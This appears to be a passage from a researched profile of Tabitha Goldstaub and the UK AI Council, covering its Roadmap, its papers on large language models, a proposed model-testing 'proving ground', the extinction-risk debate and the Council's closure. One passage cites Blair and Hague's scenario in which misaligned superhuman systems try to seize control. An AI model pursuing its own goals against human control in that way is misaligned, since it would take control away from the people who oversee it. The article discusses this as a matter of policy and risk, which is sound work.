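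The law on automated decisions has since moved in a different direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to let software take important decisions alone. People keep the right to know about such a decision, to challenge it and to ask for a human to review it. These protections are useful, but they are individual rights, which the Council argued were not enough. The government's January 2026 report mentions the Act only in connection with schemes that help customers share their data with other firms.

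### A reshaped Turing Institute

The Council praised the Alan Turing Institute, which had 369 fellows by 2020, but thought its original system of member universities shut out excellent researchers elsewhere. It proposed making the institute the headquarters of a network of regional centres, which would do research and retrain local workers. The institute would need "assured long term public sector funding" for this, because it could not plan or lead a national effort with an uncertain budget.

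The Council had a conflict of interest here. Sir Adrian Smith, one of its members, was the Turing's chief executive, and the outside contributors included one of the Turing's programme directors and a trustee. The Roadmap does not explain how the Council handled this. The recommendation may still have been sound, but it would have been more persuasive coming from people with no connection to the institute.

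Ministers accepted much of the plan. In the strategy, they described the Turing as the hub of a future network of research centres. In 2022 they reported that a public research funder was increasing its investment, but gave no figure. In 2024 the institute secured £100 million over five years.

That money did not bring the stability the Council had hoped for. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair demanding that it focus on defence and national security, under leaders suited to that work. He warned that the government could review the institute's longer-term funding. Staff had already protested about how managers were running the institute, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. A later UK Government press release quotes Mark Girolami as acting chief executive.

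The Council had also wanted the Turing to lead on security, but alongside ethics, and with universities, businesses and civil groups helping to set its direction. Five years of funding is fairly long for public research, but it is not very "assured" if a minister can reconsider it after one year.

### What the Roadmap left out

Published reactions were friendly and mostly came from organisations with an interest in the subject. techUK, on whose board Goldstaub sat, welcomed the Roadmap and urged the government to act "at pace". Clifford Chance called the Roadmap's suggestions "deeply ambitious and innovative". No detailed criticism from the time seems to exist, although the Roadmap has some clear weaknesses.

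The Council did not cost or rank its proposals, so ministers could agree with nearly all of them while choosing those that cost least or that they already intended to carry out. The Council anticipated some of this criticism, writing that the Roadmap was neither a draft strategy nor "an instruction manual", and that the government would need a strategy to set priorities. It also insisted that what might look like a restatement of general principles was a demand for lasting change. This is a reasonable defence for a short report covering everything from schools to the military. But the members knew the field better than most ministers, and it would have been valuable to know which three or four proposals they thought mattered most.

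The omission of jobs is more surprising, because Goldstaub first became interested in writing about AI because of the risk to women's work. The Roadmap doesn't estimate which workers were most exposed, and it offers them little help beyond retraining, which it proposed to encourage through tax relief for employers. The Lords committee asked the Council in December 2020 to identify the industries most at risk, but this was probably too late to affect the text. The government has since set up a unit to study AI's effect on work, with advice from businesses and trade unions.

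The Council warned that automating public services could endanger the rights of the poorest people, and suggested independent ethics committees to oversee such projects. It said much less about longer-term dangers. It proposed a research programme on "safe, ethical, explainable" AI, but did not discuss artificial general intelligence or the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems, even though it asked the government to look up to fifty years ahead. Ministers discussed both general AI and catastrophic risks in the strategy that September.

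## How did she and the AI Council treat AI risk as large language models arrived?

Goldstaub does not appear to have said in public whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction. The AI Council set out its concerns about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a December 2022 memo and a longer April 2023 briefing that she helped to write. Its members worried mostly about British dependence on foreign companies, harms that were already visible, and hostile states. They wrote nothing in either paper about AI escaping human control. The Council held its last meeting in June 2023, when ministers were planning a global summit on AI safety.

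### The December 2022 memo

The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) treats Britain doing too little as the greatest danger. It is a draft with no named author, so it is evidence of the Council's position but not of Goldstaub's own. The Cambridge page *AI Council* describes the December paper as a letter to the science minister.

The Council argued that only large technology firms, most of them American or Chinese, had the money, computing power and expertise to build these models. British start-ups lacked long-term capital, and academics lacked computing power. If the government did nothing, it risked "handing the keys" to overseas companies and would find the gap harder to close each year. The Council therefore wanted a "national and sovereign" capability, with public bodies as early customers whose spending would help British suppliers grow.

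The memo suggested working with applied AI companies that were British founded, headquartered and owned. Faculty fitted that description, and Marc Warner of Faculty sat on the Council. The memo contains no declaration of interests, and it is unclear what part, if any, he played in writing it.

The Council wrote more about security than about any other AI risk. It thought hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation and to engage British personnel in chat rooms. It warned that within two to five years models might scan software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them in real time, or search the web for clues to the identity of undercover agents. The warning about software was a good one, since by 2026 models could find and exploit flaws in real programs. The Council was less accurate in expecting open-source models to develop much more slowly than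 the leading commercial ones, as the best open models are now only months behind.

### A proving ground for AI

The AI Council's April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, is the nearest thing to a statement by Goldstaub on these models, though she was one of five contributors. Neil Lawrence led the group that wrote it, in collaboration with Goldstaub, Dame Wendy Hall, Warner and Nick Jennings of Loughborough University. The text does not show who contributed which idea.

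The group called for two kinds of intervention. One was to press on with the general AI policies in the Roadmap and the National AI Strategy, such as AI literacy, research funding and better-equipped regulators. The other was to build national capability in foundation models, which companies train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. (Large language models are one kind.) The group wanted this capability to perform seven functions:

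- scrutinise: test what models can and cannot do;
- steward: develop standards for responsible research and make sure developers follow them;
- grow: strengthen British companies through public purchasing and private investment;
- promote: encourage public services to use AI, with safeguards;
- innovate: give researchers, businesses and public bodies shared infrastructure for open research;
- collaborate: work with other countries and raise the UK's profile;
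- secure: give the country the advanced AI it needs for national security, and the means to respond to new threats.

Only scrutiny and stewardship are mainly about making AI safer. The group covered scrutiny in the most detail, in an annex proposing an AI "proving ground".

They modelled it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in aviation to Europe. By the Second World War, NACA's engineers and test pilots at Langley Field in Virginia were testing each new aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before it entered service. When a fault appeared in use, they recreated it and worked with the manufacturer to fix it. They also turned what they learned into standards, such as NACA's requirements for how an aeroplane should handle, which the engineer Bob Gilruth published in 1941.

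The group drew three lessons from this history: the laboratory had a national reputation, it tested aircraft without building them, and its researchers worked closely with the people who flew. An AI proving ground would likewise test models built by companies or commissioned by the government. Its scientists would work with engineers in industry and government on problems that arose in using models for national priorities. If a hospital wanted a model to summarise patients' records, for example, the proving ground could measure how often the model left out an allergy, and look for the cause, before any doctor relied on it.

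The Council had been moving towards this practical idea before ChatGPT came out. According to its minutes of September 2022, members said that AI regulation needed regulators with the right expertise and effective "assurance", meaning checks that a system does what its makers claim.

But the comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft has a fairly well-defined job, whereas people use foundation models in ways no tester has thought of. The group did not explain what would count as passing, or whether the proving ground could keep a bad model off the market. NACA's results were influential partly because the American military was buying the planes, and a British laboratory would have much less influence over an American company selling chatbots to the public.

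### The risks it named, and how it judged the models

The group warned that language models could reproduce harmful biases, present false information and mislead their users. It also listed wider worries about privacy, monopoly, job losses and the marginalisation of vulnerable communities. It cited a 2021 paper for these, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Goldstaub had talked about bias more than any other risk since 2017.

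The group added malicious use and new kinds of cyber attack to these risks. It was particularly concerned that human-sounding answers give people false confidence, and suggested labels for AI-generated material and more public education. It also went a little further on jobs than the Roadmap, asking the government to work with industry to find out how AI might affect workers.

The briefing's account of what the models could do soon became outdated. The group wrote that developers could adapt them to different tasks, "albeit of a similar nature", and that they did "not display the type of intelligence expected from humans". By 2026 a single model could carry out long programming projects and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, which are not similar tasks. The claim about intelligence depends partly on definition, but a minister who read that sentence in 2023 would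 have expected much less capable models than those that followed.

The group had a stronger basis for saying that a plausible answer is not necessarily accurate, which is still true. It also told the government to prepare for "rapid discontinuities in AI capabilities".

### Extinction enters the debate

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as AI Council member Lila Ibrahim, then Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. In August 2026 she told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

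On 6 June 2023 Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, warning against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He wanted ministers to concentrate on measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill, and on helping existing regulators deal with AI. He mentioned his seat on the Council below his signature but signed alone. Neither his letter nor Ibrahim's signature is evidence of what Goldstaub thought.

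The best argument for Lawrence's emphasis on present harms is that they have identifiable victims, and governments already know how to address many of these harms. During the summit that followed, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an older man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him", according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Lawrence told The Record, in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, that even someone who accepts the idea of artificial general intelligence still has to decide what regulators should do about it now.

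Some critics also distrust the companies' motives. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying outsiders. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who played down the dangers of their product. These concerns are a good reason not to let companies set the agenda, but a claim can be true even if it suits the person making it. The signatories also included university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

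The case for concentrating on extreme risk is that nobody could learn from an extinction, so governments would have to prepare before they had proof. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague described how one might happen. Systems smarter than people, with goals that developers had failed to align with human ones, could try to seize control to achieve them. Blair and Hague doubted that companies would prevent this unaided, because competition gives them a reason to put safety second. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) cites the internet as a precedent. Engineers designed it without security in mind, and an early meeting of governments might have helped to avoid that mistake.

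Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported public alarm at researchers' estimates of 10%, 20% or more. These estimates are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. But this uncertainty also makes it hard to justify ignoring the risk.

Rishi Sunak's government gave extreme risk much more prominence than the Council had. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published a paper that raised the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals and destroying humanity. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of an AI safety start-up, called this a "bold claim" in comments to the Science Media Centre. The summit was held on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the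 AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Delegates concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk, CSIS reported. Most of the people worried about extinction, however, were concerned about later models.

The two emphases overlap a good deal in practice. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* put misuse and loss of control first on the summit's agenda, but also included bias, crime and election disruption. A laboratory with early access to a model can test it for both racial bias and hacking ability. Blair and Hague proposed a laboratory called Sentinel that looks much like the Council's proving ground. However, they also wanted it to develop ways of containing dangerous systems, and thought the law might eventually require companies to submit their models.

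The Council's aims and concern about extinction are harder to reconcile on speed, because the Council wanted Britain to build and adopt large language models quickly, while some people who worried about extinction wanted companies to slow down. The two also compete for ministers' attention. Most of the civil society groups that came for the Bletchley summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit itself.

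### How the Council ended

Goldstaub chaired a virtual meeting of the AI Council on 26 April 2023. According to the Council's minutes, an official described the new Foundation Model Taskforce and its initial £100 million, and members offered their support. Goldstaub agreed to gather a smaller group to discuss how the government should monitor AI risks under its planned regulatory framework. The Council's own future does not seem to have come up at the meeting.

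On 13 June Blair and Hague called for ministers to dissolve the Council. They complained that the government's advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The complaint has some merit, since the Council wrote its memo only weeks after ChatGPT's release. But the memo asked for much of what Blair and Hague wanted, including sovereign capability and faster government action. They also wanted ministers to prioritise advice from leading global technology companies, which knew the most about the newest models but also had the most to gain or lose from regulation.

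Eight days later, Goldstaub told members that this was their last meeting as a group. According to the AI Council's minutes of June 2023, an official from the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described a looser arrangement, in which the department would consult individual experts when it needed them. Members asked that the new arrangement still provide "critical challenge" and a diversity of viewpoints. They then discussed safety research and said the UK should try to influence AI systems before companies released them. The minutes do not attribute these remarks to anyone, so Goldstaub's opinion is unknown.

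In its notice of 7 July, *AI Council*, the government said members' terms were ending and a wider group of advisers would complement the Taskforce. Asked in Parliament that October why the Council had closed, the minister Paul Scully (2023) added in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that the change would broaden the range of advice. He was also asked whether any Council members had joined the Taskforce, but did not answer.

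The expiry of members' terms is a weak explanation for the Council's closure. Members could serve for up to three years, but ministers had kept the Council going for four and could have appointed new people. Thom Carter reported Blair and Hague's recommendation alongside the closure in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council*. The recommendation may have contributed, but the government had already promised in March to review the Council's role. Ministers probably saw less need for a standing committee once they had a well-funded taskforce.

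The sharpest criticism came a few months later, over the closure of a sister body. In September 2023 The Record revealed that the government had quietly closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where Lawrence was interim chair. A former member pointed out that the board had kept minutes, whereas officials would now contact individual experts from a pool. The same objection applies to the Council's replacement, because it is much harder to find out which experts a department has contacted than to look up who attended Goldstaub's meetings and roughly what they discussed.

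### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

On 18 June 2023, three days before the Council's last meeting, the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce. He had written in the Financial Times that year of the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI". In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government made safety research his main job before the summit and announced that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. He and Lawrence later appeared together at a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on language models, recorded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

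The Frontier AI Taskforce, as ministers were by then calling it, announced in its second progress report that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks. It had recruited Jade Leung, an AI governance specialist from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, among others, so Hogarth's team had not entirely abandoned the Council's concerns. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Michelle Donelan (2023) told the Lords on 2 November that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias.

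The institute does much of the scrutiny described in the April 2023 briefing. It tests advanced models, some before release, but leaves building them to companies. It also contributes to security, standards and international work. But it looks mainly for dangerous abilities, whereas the Council's proving ground would also have tested whether a model worked well enough for a public service to rely on. The government pursues growth and adoption outside the institute. For example, in its response to the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, it set out to find a private partner for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts.

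Goldstaub's group was probably not responsible for the institute. Ministers had announced the Taskforce in March 2023, before the briefing was finished, and the Taskforce's later emphasis on catastrophic risk is closer to what Blair and Hague wanted.

### What Goldstaub has said herself

Goldstaub came closest to commenting publicly on extreme risk in about 2021, when Metcalf mentioned meeting someone who thought AI was the biggest threat to the next generation. Goldstaub replied that AI was inescapable, "so let's get it working for us rather than feeling threatened by it". She was talking about schools, and neither mentioned extinction. The remark suggests a hopeful temperament. While chairing the Council, she told the podcast Secret Leaders that there were better experts than her to advise the government, but that it needed someone to be "the glue" and was probably looking for "someone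 as optimistic as me".

She does not seem to have commented publicly on the Bletchley summit either. Her name is not among the prominent signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays, but many people who worry about extinction never signed, so we can't infer her view from this. She also does not appear to have published a personal position on how the government should regulate AI.

There is slightly more evidence of her views on the power of technology companies. When the foundation Luminate announced that she had joined its board, its chief executive, Stephen King, warned that generative AI must not become a "turbo charger for hate and disinformation". She may have joined because she agreed with the foundation's aims. Her 2026 profile on Intro describes her work there as ensuring that "Big Tech, social platforms, and AI companies respect human rights and social justice", but does not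 specify what she would require of them. Speakers Associates, which takes bookings for her talks, now promotes her on a different theme, company boards that approve large investments in AI without knowing enough to govern it responsibly.
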